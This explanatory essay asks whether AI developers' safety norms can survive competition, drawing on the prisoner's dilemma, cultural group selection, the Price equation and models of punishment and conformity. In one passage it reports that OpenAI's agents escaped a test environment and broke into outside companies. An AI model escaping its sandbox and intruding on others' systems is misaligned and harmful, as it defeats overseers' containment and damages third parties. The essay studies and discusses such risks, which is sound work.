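# Can safety norms survive competition among AI developers?

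## What are safety norms, and how can competition select against them?

A safety norm in AI development is a practice that developers expect of one another to reduce harm, whether or not the law requires it. One example is testing a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Such practices take time and money, so a developer that follows them may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could push AI companies to invest less in safety than they themselves would prefer.

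The companies most important to this question are the frontier developers, which build models at or near the highest current level of capability. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* lists four leaders in the United States: Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). They compete with Meta and with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, whose open-weight models anyone can download and run.

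### Norms, policies and laws

A safety norm exists when AI developers expect a practice of one another and would object if one of them dropped it. It differs from a law, which a government enforces, and from a private policy, which binds only the company that wrote it and can be rewritten by that company's managers.

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests the new model for dangerous capabilities, including whether it could help cyberattackers. The company may then delay the release, restrict access or keep the model from general use (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. So far, this testing is a policy. It becomes a norm once people at OpenAI or Google would consider it a breach for Anthropic to skip the testing, and hold themselves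 to the same standard.

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model acquires them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google later published theirs, and by then outsiders could reasonably ask why a frontier developer didn't have one.

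An agreement to pause at a stated level of risk demands more of a developer, which must promise to stop training or withhold a model once the model passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Anthropic's policy contained such a promise until February 2026, according to the blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. In November 2026 the company did delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Anthropic made the decision to delay alone, and it did not commit other developers to pause.

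A voluntary safety practice can move towards becoming a legal requirement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with nearly the same access as employees, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House is considering whether to give it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took the terms to mean that companies should press ahead and police themselves. The signatures are weak evidence of a norm because they don't show whether the other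 companies would object if one skipped an audit.

### Safety that pays and safety that does not

Some safety work pays for itself. Business customers will pay more for a model that works reliably and does not embarrass them, and they may leave if they do not get one. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists legal liability, higher security costs and lost trust among business customers as ways a failure could hurt Anthropic's shareholders. A developer that cared only about profit would still test for such failures.

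Other harms fall on people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car. Drivers can punish the manufacturer by buying another make, but pedestrians can't, so the danger to them costs the manufacturer little unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

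Courts may be unable to make a developer pay for all the harm a catastrophe causes. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so others bear any damage beyond the point of bankruptcy. Askell and colleagues point out that this cap gives the company reason to underweight the very worst outcomes.

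A lower risk of catastrophe is therefore close to what economists call a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who did not help provide it. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* gives the two usual tests for sorting goods: whether the supplier can restrict the good to particular consumers, and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Anthropic can restrict a reliable model to paying customers, but everyone benefits from a safer world, including its rivals. An actor that benefits from a norm without helping to uphold it is a free rider.

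A single test may serve both purposes, so the division is not clean. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the episode forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI therefore bore some of the consequences of the failure itself. A developer's incentive to take a precaution depends on how much of the benefit it receives, compared with what it spends on the precaution.

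A small example with invented numbers shows why. Developers A and B are each about to release a model worth 10 units to them. Testing it thoroughly reduces that value by 3, through staff time and delay. Releasing an untested model risks an accident, and the fallout (public anger, emergency rules for the whole industry) reduces the value to each developer by 2 on average, whichever of them released it.

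| | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 5, B gets 8 |
| **A skips the test** | A gets 8, B gets 5 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If B tests, A gets 7 by testing and 8 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 5 by testing and 6 by skipping. Either way, A gains 1 by skipping, because skipping saves it 3 and it bears only 2 of the damage it causes. B has the same payoffs, so both skip and get 6 each when they could have had 7. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each actor does better for itself by not cooperating, but all do worse when everyone acts that way. This form of it is called the prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out harm to the public, so each untested release could do 50 units of damage to outsiders without changing either developer's choice.

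Suppose that customers will pay 2 more for a tested model. A then gets 9 by testing against 8 by skipping if B tests, and 7 against 6 if B does not. The dilemma is gone, and A will test even without a norm. A fine of 2 for skipping would have the same effect. Askell and colleagues give roughly this explanation for why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not all race to the bottom on safety. They argue that regulation, liability and customers have made companies in older industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

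As the table assumes, safety work can set an AI developer back. Anthropic told investors that it had put off training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft, and that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). It is harder to say how much a month's delay hurts a developer. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage to moving first, but they concede that latecomers do better in many markets. If delay does little harm, so that testing takes less than 2 from a developer's payoff, each developer gains by testing and the dilemma disappears.

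The table also assumes that companies are motivated only by profit. Askell and colleagues call this a worst-case assumption, do not believe it themselves, and add that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help make them so. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that this legal form requires directors to balance stockholders' returns against the interests of the people affected by the company's conduct. Such motives can change a company's own payoffs, but not those of its rivals.

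Askell and colleagues define the problem more loosely than the table does, as one in which a developer defects *given what it expects others to do*. Under that definition, a developer may skip the test only because it expects its rival to skip it, in which case a believable promise from the rival to test would be enough to change its mind. In the table, a promise is not enough, because A still gains by skipping the test even if B sincerely promises to run it. The developers would need an enforceable agreement. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, and the signatories acknowledged that no developer could realistically slow down alone. Martin likewise describes Anthropic and OpenAI as unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Such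 statements are consistent with both definitions, so they don't show whether a believable promise would be enough or an enforceable agreement is needed.

### Selection without genes

Competition can produce the result shown in the table even if managers don't make the calculations it depicts. Selection is any process that makes some practices more common because those who follow them survive, grow or attract more imitators. Practices can spread this way without genes. A developer's practices cover more of the market as it grows and end if it fails. Managers also copy whatever seems to work for a rival. Engineers and investors move to the companies they think will win, which gives those companies more people and money to continue their practices.

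Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers who test hold 80 per cent of a market and grow by 20 per cent a year, while developers who skip the test hold the other 20 per cent and grow by 50 per cent. The testers' share falls to 57 per cent after five years and 30 per cent after ten, even though every tester has kept its policy and increased its sales. Testing has gone from the usual practice to a minority one, and a newcomer that copies the usual practice will now skip the test.

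Many observers think real customers and investors do reward speed that strongly, though this is an empirical question. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, points to an expected $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years, which developers must recoup by outpacing competitors, and to customers who may switch to cheaper open-weight models. Karpf, a critic of Amodei, describes a few companies racing for market share and investors' cash in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), and adds that regulation can change which uses of a technology the market rewards.

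Selection can also favour safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and he grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". The mechanism is plausible, but it only works for practices that recruits can see and care about, so it wouldn't deter a company from skipping a test that outsiders never hear about.

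### Levels

Selection can act on units of different sizes. The level of selection is the kind of unit whose success or failure determines which practices spread.

The smallest unit of selection here is the employee. Sharma imagines a launch for which the safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release and the finance chief foresees a shortfall in the quarter's revenue. If a company keeps promoting people who ship on time, after some years few of its managers will ask for delays, whatever the written policy says. Companies are the next unit, and they win or lose customers and capital. Above them are groups of companies, such as those that share a testing standard, which may prosper or decline together. Nations also compete, and Axios reports that American developers and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Humanity is the largest unit and the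 one that a catastrophe would strike. But selection needs several units, some of which outlast others, and there is only one humanity, so selection cannot favor caution at this level.

Multilevel selection is selection acting at two or more levels at once, often in opposite directions. In the table, a developer that skips the test beats a partner that tests, by 8 to 5, so selection within a pair works against the norm. But two developers that both test get 7 each, while two that both skip get 6 each, so selection between pairs favors the norm. Theorists have worked out when selection between groups can outweigh selection within them.

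Amodei's September plan covers several of the same levels. Anthropic would take the first step alone, the second requires the whole industry, and the third requires governments that distrust one another. The later steps are harder to arrange, but they offer most of the benefit of restraint. Can a safety norm last among competing companies and nations if it puts the developer who follows it at a disadvantage and mostly benefits everyone else, and what would have to be true for it to last?

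## When can group selection preserve a costly norm?

Charles Darwin faced a version of this question when he tried to explain human morality. In *The Descent of Man*, he conceded that a high moral standard gives a person "but a slight or no advantage" over others in the same tribe. But he thought that a tribe with many loyal and brave members, willing to help each other and put the tribe's good before their own, would defeat most other tribes. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, who are among the main proponents of cultural group selection, start from this passage in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* (2011). According to this theory, learned practices spread because groups that have them survive longer, grow faster, attract members from other groups or are copied by them.

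The standard objection is that free riders gain ground within every tribe, including the victorious ones. If a member of Darwin's tribe hangs back in battle, the others protect him while he runs less risk than they do, so he is more likely to live and raise children. Brave people can become more common overall only if tribes with many of them replace other tribes faster than free riders multiply within tribes. That requires tribes to differ a good deal in how many brave members they have, and those differences shrink as people marry or move into neighboring tribes. *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism* (Bowles 2006) reports that many researchers therefore judged selection between groups too weak to matter. Testing that judgment requires a way to measure the strength of selection between groups against that of selection within them.

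### An equation for selection at two levels

The population geneticist George Price published such a method in the early 1970s. *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation* (Henrich, 2003) derives it step by step and shows that it works for learned behavior as well as for genes. The same steps work for AI developers.

Divide the developers into groups. For each group, let q be its share of all developers, x the fraction of its members that keep a safety norm, and w its growth compared with the average, so that a group with w = 1.1 grows 10 per cent more than average. After one round of competition the group makes up qw of the total, and its norm-keeping fraction has changed from x to x + Δx. Write X for the fraction of all developers that keep the norm, and Σ for adding up over the groups. Then

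ΔX = Σ qw(x + Δx) − Σ qx

and collecting the terms gives

ΔX = Σ q(w − 1)x + Σ qwΔx

The first sum is the covariance between a group's growth and its norm-keeping fraction. It is positive if groups with a higher fraction of norm-keepers grow faster. The second sum is the average change inside the groups, with more weight on those that grew. This decomposition is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever made the groups grow.

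Costs and benefits come in with the assumption that both effects are proportional. Let B be the net group benefit: how much faster a group grows if all its members keep the norm than if none do, after subtracting what they pay to keep it. Let C be the individual cost: how much more slowly a norm-keeper grows than a norm-breaker in the same group. The first sum then equals B times the variance of x between groups. Inside a group the norm loses ground in proportion to C times x(1 − x), which is the variance within that group. This is largest when the group is evenly divided, and zero when its members all behave alike, because then nobody is there to exploit or be exploited. The result is

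ΔX = B × (variance between groups) − C × (average variance within groups)

The norm spreads if B/C is greater than the variance within groups divided by the variance between them. Geneticists summarize the two variances in one number, F_ST, the share of all variation in a trait that lies between groups. F_ST is 0 if every group has the same fraction of norm-keepers, and 1 if each group is unanimous but some groups keep the norm and others don't. In these terms the condition for the norm to spread is

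B/C > (1 − F_ST)/F_ST

which is Bowles's condition turned upside down.

| F_ST | Net group benefit needed for each unit of individual cost |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 |

In a hypothetical industry, eight developers of equal size form two groups of four. Three developers in group A test their models before release, but only one in group B does. The fractions that test, 0.75 and 0.25, each differ from the overall fraction of 0.5 by 0.25, so the variance between groups is 0.25 squared, or 0.0625. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. F_ST, the share of the total variance that lies between groups, is therefore 0.0625/0.25 = 0.25, and the group benefit must be more than three times the individual cost for group selection to preserve testing.

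To see what happens exactly at that threshold, suppose, again with invented figures, that testing lowers a developer's growth by 10 percentage points and that a group in which everyone tests grows 30 points faster than one in which nobody does.

| | Growth of a developer that tests | Growth of a developer that skips | Testers' share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 20% | 30% | falls from 75% to 73.5% |
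| **Group B** | 0% | 10% | falls from 25% to 23.3% |

Testers' share falls within each group, but they still make up half of the industry because most of them are in the group that grew more. With a group benefit of 40 points, their overall share would rise to 50.5 per cent, and with 20 points it would fall to 49.4 per cent.

The condition covers only one round. If the two groups never split, recruit or start over, the share of developers that test keeps falling in each, and after about 13 rounds only half of group A still tests. Eventually no developer tests, and a larger group benefit would only delay this. A norm with a fixed individual cost lasts only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups, such as when developers that test keep leaving mixed groups to form new ones together.

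### How different are real groups?

Sewall Wright, the geneticist who devised F_ST, guessed that it might be about 0.02 for human groups. At that value a costly trait would need to produce benefits 49 times its cost, which would rule out group selection in practice. Bowles collected genetic measurements from recent hunter-gatherers, whose way of life may resemble that of early humans, and found a median of 0.076, which lowers the required ratio to about 12. The estimates range from 0.007 among neighboring !Kung groups in southern Africa (a ratio of about 142) to 0.17 among native Siberian populations (about 5).

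Bowles then asked whether early humans could have met even the lower requirement. Food sharing was part of the answer. When members pool some of what they get, an altruist falls less far behind the rest of the group, so C shrinks. Suppose a habit reduces a person's expected offspring by 3 per cent, groups are large, and F_ST is 0.076. Suppose also that a group of only altruists always survives a contest for its territory, while a group with none always fails. By Bowles's formula, the habit spreads only if such contests occur in at least 18 per cent of generations. If members share two thirds of what they obtain, 6 per cent is enough. Altruists can also raise F_ST by shunning or expelling free riders, as many foragers do. But those who do the expelling are worse off for it while the whole group benefits, so this behaviour needs its own explanation.

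All of these figures are for genes. Learned practices can differ far more between groups, because newcomers can adopt a group's habits but keep their own genes. *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope...* (Bell, Richerson and McElreath, 2009) compared neighboring countries and found an F_ST of about 0.08 for answers to a survey of values and about 0.005 for genes. At those values, the benefit to the group must be roughly 12 times the cost for a learned trait and 200 times for a genetic one. Culture makes selection between large groups much easier, but a twelvefold benefit is still a demanding requirement.

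The rule may also overstate how easily cooperation survives because, as Akdeniz and van Veelen point out in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, it assumes every group competes equally with every other. They modeled groups arranged in a ring, in which a successful group replaces one of its two neighbors. People move between adjacent groups and successful groups copy themselves next door, so cooperative groups end up side by side and compete mainly with each other. Cooperation then needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost than it would if groups competed at a distance, in some cases much higher. Predicting whether cooperation will survive therefore requires knowing which groups compete with each other, as well as F_ST. With only two or three groups, the difference disappears because every group neighbors every other, but having so few groups creates a worse problem.

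### When there are only a few groups

The Price condition concerns average changes. In a small population luck can decide whether a behavior takes over or dies out, and Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, worked out what this does to cooperation. In their model a cooperator pays a cost c to give another member of the group a benefit b. Members who do well have more offspring, who stay in the group. A group that has reached its maximum size, n, usually loses a random member for each new one. Now and then it splits in two instead, and a random group dies to make room, so that there are always m groups. Traulsen and Nowak count cooperation as favored if the descendants of a single cooperator take over the whole population more often than those of an individual whose behavior made no difference. When groups are numerous, this happens if

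b/c > 1 + n/m

For group selection to favor cooperation, the benefit must be more than 1.5 times the cost with ten groups of five, and more than 6 times the cost with ten groups of fifty. Cooperation therefore does best when there are many small groups.

The rule assumes that payoffs only slightly affect reproduction, that nobody moves between groups, and that groups split so rarely that each is all cooperators or all defectors by the time it splits. If people can move between groups, the threshold rises by the average number of migrants a group sends out in its lifetime.

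For small numbers of groups, the exact condition is b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), because cooperators must take over twice. They must first take over their own group, where they do worse than defectors by an amount proportional to b + (n − 1)c. Their group must then take over the others, where it has an advantage proportional to (m − 1)(b − c). With three groups of four, the advantage outweighs the handicap only if b is more than five times c. With two groups of four, b − c would have to be greater than b + 3c, which is impossible, so no benefit, however large, can make a lone cooperator's descendants more likely to take over than they would be by chance alone.

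This is consistent with the earlier example, in which two groups were enough. Half of the developers in that example already tested their models, and the question was whether they could hold that share for one round. Traulsen and Nowak start with one cooperator and ask whether cooperators will take over completely, so their result bears more on how a norm starts than on how it survives. It is still discouraging for anyone hoping that rivalry between, say, the United States and China will select for caution. Nations don't split or die at the rates the model assumes, but a world of two blocs has only one contest between groups that a cautious bloc could win.

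### Three routes from group to group

In Darwin's account, a good norm spreads because groups that hold it outlast groups that don't. Learned practices may also spread when members of a struggling group imitate a more successful one or leave to join it. All three processes could operate among AI developers. Amodei's "Race to the Top" combines migration with imitation, since recruits choose one company over another and the losing company then copies the winner's practice.

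Each route makes groups more alike, and so does ordinary mixing. Henrich imagines two equal groups, one made up of altruists and the other of egoists, that exchange 5 per cent of their members every generation. F_ST starts at 1. Leaving selection aside, ten generations of mixing bring it down to about 0.12, so that altruism would then have to return about seven times its cost, and by about the fortieth generation nearly all the variation lies within the groups. Genes have little to set against this. For learned practices, several forces push the other way:

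- People tend to copy the majority. If three of the four people a newcomer observes do a thing one way, conformist learning gives the newcomer a better than 75 per cent chance of doing it that way too.
- People copy a few prestigious members, so groups with different leaders drift apart.
- Members punish those who depart from the local custom.
- Complicated institutions are hard for outsiders to copy, because even insiders may not fully understand how they work.

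The most important factor in the models is that a behavior's payoff depends on what others do. Henrich illustrates this with two early human groups, one that communicates by gesture and one that speaks. A speaker who joins the gesturers has nobody to talk to and soon learns to gesture. Selection within each group therefore preserves the difference between them, even when people move back and forth. Speech works in the dark and leaves the hands free, so the speaking group may do better in the long run and replace the other.

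Boyd and colleagues simulated this kind of situation with 500 groups of 100 people and two norms. Half the groups started with each norm, and people did better by following whichever norm was common in their group. Each person compared themselves with someone else, who came from another group 2 per cent of the time, and tended to switch norms if that person was doing better. The share of variation lying between groups fell quickly to about 0.2 when this tendency was weak, but settled at about 0.8 when it was strong. With a strong tendency, the share stayed high even in very large groups.

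This differs from the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B, in which each gains by skipping the test whatever its rival does. Boyd and colleagues state that their imitation model does not help a practice that is costly in every group, because nothing then maintains the variation between groups. The theory's strongest results apply to norms that are worth keeping once most others keep them. It therefore matters a great deal whether a developer would choose to test if it believed its rivals would. If so, competition between groups can select the safer of two self-supporting customs. If the developer would still gain by skipping, conformity or punishment must offset that gain before groups differ enough for selection between them to have much effect.

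Strong local custom protects a good norm from outsiders' bad habits, but it also keeps good norms from replacing bad ones elsewhere. In one version of the simulation, only one group held the better norm. People elsewhere who copied it did worse than their neighbors, who all followed the old norm, and they soon dropped it. The better norm survived in its original group but did not spread, even though that group was visibly better off.

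### How fast can a norm spread?

Selection between groups is slow. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can group-functional behaviors evolve by cultural group selection?*, used anthropologists' records of warfare in New Guinea to find out how often groups disappear. *The New Guinea Puzzle*, by Turchin, reports that they found extinction rates of between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of clans per 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7 per cent. The rate was 18 per cent among the Mae Enga, one of the best-documented peoples. A clan that lost a war usually broke up, and most of its members survived and went to live with relatives in other clans. From such rates, the three researchers estimated that a single group-beneficial practice would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread.

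A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose that only clans without the practice die out, at the median rate, and that the surviving clans fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the practice to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation, and the practice takes 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread from 10 per cent of clans to 90 per cent. This is optimistic, because real clans with the practice also die out, through bad luck, bad ground or strong neighbors.

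Turchin adds that high death rates among clans are little evidence of selection between larger groups. In New Guinea, clans of the same people fought fiercely, but mountains and forest made conquest on a larger scale difficult. The island has more than 1,000 languages, which means that whole peoples have rarely replaced one another, so selection at that level was very weak. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, a few peoples spread their languages over thousands of kilometers. In AI, too, a high failure rate among startups is no evidence of selection between industries or nations.

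A norm can spread much faster by imitation than by the extinction of groups that lack it. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (Boyd and Richerson, 2002) models people who copy successful individuals, including some in neighboring groups. When a better norm becomes common in one group, some people in neighboring groups see its members doing well and copy the norm. Once enough people in a neighboring group have adopted it, individuals there benefit from following it too, and the rest adopt it. That group then influences its own neighbors in the same way. Imitation also lets groups combine good norms that arose in different places, which would be hard if each norm had to spread by destroying the groups without it.

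The norm spreads in this model only if each group looks closely at a few others, at least one of which already keeps the norm. If people choose whom to copy from the whole population, as they did in the simulation where the norm stayed in its original group, a single good example has too little influence to change any other group. Frontier developers do watch a few rivals closely, as the model requires. But the model also requires that those who keep the norm visibly prosper, and avoiding a catastrophe doesn't make a developer visibly more successful.

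### The dispute over imitation

*Cultural Transmission Can Inhibit the Evolution of Altruistic Helping* (Lehmann, Feldman and Foster, 2008) argues that culture can make costly helping harder to evolve, contrary to the view that it generally makes cooperation easier. The paper compares helping that spreads because helpers' groups have more offspring with helping that spreads because people copy whoever is doing well. In both cases, helping neighbors makes them more successful and therefore stronger rivals. When their success produces more offspring, some of those offspring leave, which reduces competition within the group. But a practice that spreads by imitation can reach another group without leaving the first, so the helper still competes with all the neighbors they helped, and others now copy those neighbors instead of the helper.

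In Lehmann and colleagues' model of pure imitation, giving something up to help others never spread, but giving something up to harm them could. People copied whoever was more successful, and harming neighbors made a person look successful by comparison. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that competing firms might judge whom to copy by market share. By this reasoning, a developer that gave its safety tools to nearby rivals could lose influence over industry practice, and one that held its rivals back could gain it.

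They found that culture does not always hinder cooperation. If helping affects the number of offspring, and members of a group mostly copy one leader, the group becomes so uniform that free riders have few helpers to exploit. For example, if each person copies the leader with a probability of 90 per cent and 10 per cent of the young move away, their formula implies that helping spreads in groups of any size when its benefit is more than about 2.2 times its cost.

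Boyd and colleagues replied that they had never claimed every kind of cultural learning favors cooperation. They traced the disagreement to different assumptions. Lehmann's group assumed that imitation changes behavior slowly compared with the flow of practices between groups, so that only chance keeps groups different, and in the main version of their model, helping was costly in every group. Boyd and colleagues assumed that imitation is fast and that norms support themselves once common. They cited histories of new practices taking over whole communities in less than a generation, and sharp moral differences between peoples living a few kilometers apart.

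They also ran a simulation with realistic rates of group extinction, using 50 groups of 1,000 people. Only one group began with the better norm. A group where nobody held the norm had a 1.5 per cent chance of dying out each year, and a group where everybody held it had no chance of dying out. Settlers from one surviving group took over each empty place. Over 500 simulated years the norm spread through the population, and the share of variation between groups stayed near 0.8 even though the groups were large. The spread was far quicker than genetic evolution but no quicker than Soltis's estimate, and it depended on how the empty places were filled. Settlers from one group bring a whole custom with them, whereas the refugees from a defeated New Guinea clan carried their habits into many other clans.

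The reply succeeds logically, since both models are sound but describe different conditions. Which model better fits an industry depends on how much its members copy others within their own group compared with those in other groups. Boyd and colleagues set copying from outside the group at 2 per cent. AI companies hire each other's staff and study each other's releases, so the rate of copying between them is probably much higher, which would make strong differences in safety practice harder to maintain than in the simulation.

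### What the evidence can establish

Steven Pinker has argued that group selection has no useful role in psychology or social science. Henrich answers criticism of this kind by arguing that selection between groups is a method of accounting for how traits spread, and that one can write the usual alternative explanations in the same form. He applies the Price equation to pairs of players who meet repeatedly. Some always defect, while others play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying their partner's last move. A tit-for-tat player never earns more than its partner, but the strategy can spread because two tit-for-tat players together earn more than other pairs. In his example, the advantage between pairs is 0.167 per round and the loss within pairs is fixed at 0.33, so cooperation gains once the game lasts more than about two rounds.

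If the equation fits reciprocity as well as tribal warfare, we cannot tell from it alone which of them produced a given norm. That takes evidence, and the theory is weaker there. In a review article, Richerson and several co-authors sketched the evidence from five domains, including whether culture is inherited in a way that allows it to evolve and how well rival explanations account for human cooperation. Krasnow and Delton, in a published commentary, called the sketch blank. Much of the evidence shows that groups differ in their norms, that they compete, and that some of them disappear, which makes cultural group selection plausible. Showing that it preserved a particular norm would also require evidence that groups with the norm did better because of it, and that reputation, reciprocity or self-interest would not have preserved it anyway. There are still few quantitative studies of this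 kind.

Reciprocity is a serious alternative to group selection as an explanation for how a safety norm could last among AI developers. Henrich rejects it as an explanation for cooperation in large societies because, in models of repeated games, cooperation breaks down in groups of more than about ten. But there are only four leading American developers. A safety norm could last among them because each expects that if it breaks the norm, the others will too. No group of companies would have to outcompete another.

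## How do punishment and conformity hold a norm in place?

When reciprocity is the only way to enforce a norm, a developer can answer a rival's breach only by dropping the norm itself. This also hurts the developers that were still keeping the norm, and they may drop it in turn, so one mistake can end the arrangement. Suppose each developer independently slips up in 2 per cent of release cycles. With five developers, at least one slips up in about 10 per cent of cycles, and with fifty, in about 64 per cent. The developers could agree to overlook a single breach, but then each would want to be the one that commits it. Theorists who wanted to explain cooperation in larger groups therefore turned to punishment aimed only at the offender, such as a fine, a public rebuke or exclusion from a shared project.

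Like the foragers who expel free riders, though, punishers sacrifice something for everyone's benefit. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, describe the resulting problem. Second-order free riders keep the norm but leave others to punish those who break it. They do better than the punishers, so punishers become rarer, and eventually ordinary free riding becomes advantageous again. Punishing the people who fail to punish creates the same problem, because that also requires a sacrifice. Earlier writers had assumed that a state does the punishing, that punishers lose nothing by punishing, or that the chain of punishers never ends. Henrich and Boyd found none of these assumptions satisfactory, noting, for example, that people cooperated before there were states.

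### Punishing gets cheaper as breaches get rarer

*The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson, 2003) shows how to make the problem much smaller. In its model, a cooperator gives up an amount c of its own payoff to produce a benefit that the whole group shares. A defector gets the same share and gives up nothing, so it is ahead by c however many others defect. A punisher cooperates and also gives up some payoff to punish each defector. This leaves it behind a cooperator who never punishes by k times the fraction of the group that defects.

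Suppose that cooperating lowers a member's payoff by c = 0.2, and that punishing lowers it by k = 0.2 times the share of the group that defects. When half the group defects, punishers' payoffs are 0.1 lower than those of cooperators who don't punish. When only 2 per cent defect, the gap is 0.004, a fiftieth of the payoff lost by cooperating. A tendency to conform that is far too weak to sustain cooperation directly may therefore be strong enough to sustain punishment, and punishment then makes it worthwhile to cooperate.

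In this model the force was competition between groups. The simulation had 128 groups, whose size ranged across runs from a handful of members to a few hundred. One group began with only punishers and the other 127 with only defectors. Each year the groups met in random pairs, and in 1.5 per cent of these meetings one group replaced the other. The group with fewer defectors was more likely to survive. At that rate about 17 per cent of groups disappear in a 25-year generation, close to the median for the New Guinea clans. Cooperation lasted in groups of dozens when there were punishers, but stayed common only in quite small groups without them.

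The result depends on punishers having little to do when everyone follows the norm. But somebody has to watch for breaches even in years when there are none. When Boyd and his co-authors gave punishers a substantial burden of this kind, which stayed the same however rare breaches were, competition between groups no longer preserved punishment. Among AI developers, a public rebuke is needed only after a breach, but checking whether a rival really ran its tests takes skilled staff and access every time.

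### Copying the majority

Henrich and Boyd used a different weak force, conformist learning. People in their model copy both the successful and the majority, and the weight they put on the majority, α, runs from 0 (copy only the successful) to 1 (copy only the majority). If nobody punishes, cooperation that is already common lasts only if α is above 0.5. Henrich and Boyd think this is far too high to be realistic, because a population that conformist would never adopt anything new, however useful.

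Punishment needs much less. Let e be the chance that someone who means to cooperate fails to do so by mistake, and suppose that punishing one person costs the punisher φ and the offender ρ. When almost everyone cooperates and punishes, punishers have only the mistakes to deal with, and the weight on the majority that keeps them punishing is roughly

α > eφ/ρ

If people make mistakes 2 per cent of the time and being punished lowers a person's payoff four times as much as punishing does, the strength of conformity, α, need only exceed 0.005. Each further level of punishment multiplies this threshold by Ne, where N is the size of the group and e is the rate of mistakes. In a group of 20, Ne is 0.4, so the threshold for punishing non-punishers is 0.002. People rarely have to punish at the higher levels, because someone must first break the norm by mistake and someone else must then mistakenly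 fail to punish it. As long as Ne is below 1, even the slightest conformity will be enough at some level.

Once people reliably punish at the top level, self-interest leads those one level down to punish too, to avoid being punished themselves, and so on down to the original norm. The last step fails if breaking the norm saves more than the punishment takes away, although conformity can make up part of that difference too.

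Conformity holds a group in a bad state as firmly as in a good one. Henrich and Boyd's model has a second equilibrium, in which nobody cooperates and nobody punishes, and their argument gives no reason for a group to end up in the cooperative one instead. In *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) treat this stability as useful, because selection between groups needs lasting differences between them. It is less useful to an industry that behaves as a single group and has settled on the wrong norm.

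### Punishment can protect a bad norm

The threshold for α does not depend on the benefit of cooperating, so the same argument would apply to a practice that helped nobody. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) had already shown that almost any rule can last, even one that leaves everybody worse off, if people punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish the breakers, and if being punished hurts enough.

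Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested this with groups of four. Players could keep their money or put it into a common pool, which returned only 0.8 units to the group for each unit paid in, so everyone did best if nobody contributed. Players who could not punish one another soon came close to that, contributing an average of 0.7 units a round. Players who could punish contributed 3.4, and mostly the high contributors punished the low ones. After also paying for the punishment, they finished 10.8 units poorer on average. When a second set of people read the rules, more than half judged it very inappropriate to contribute nothing.

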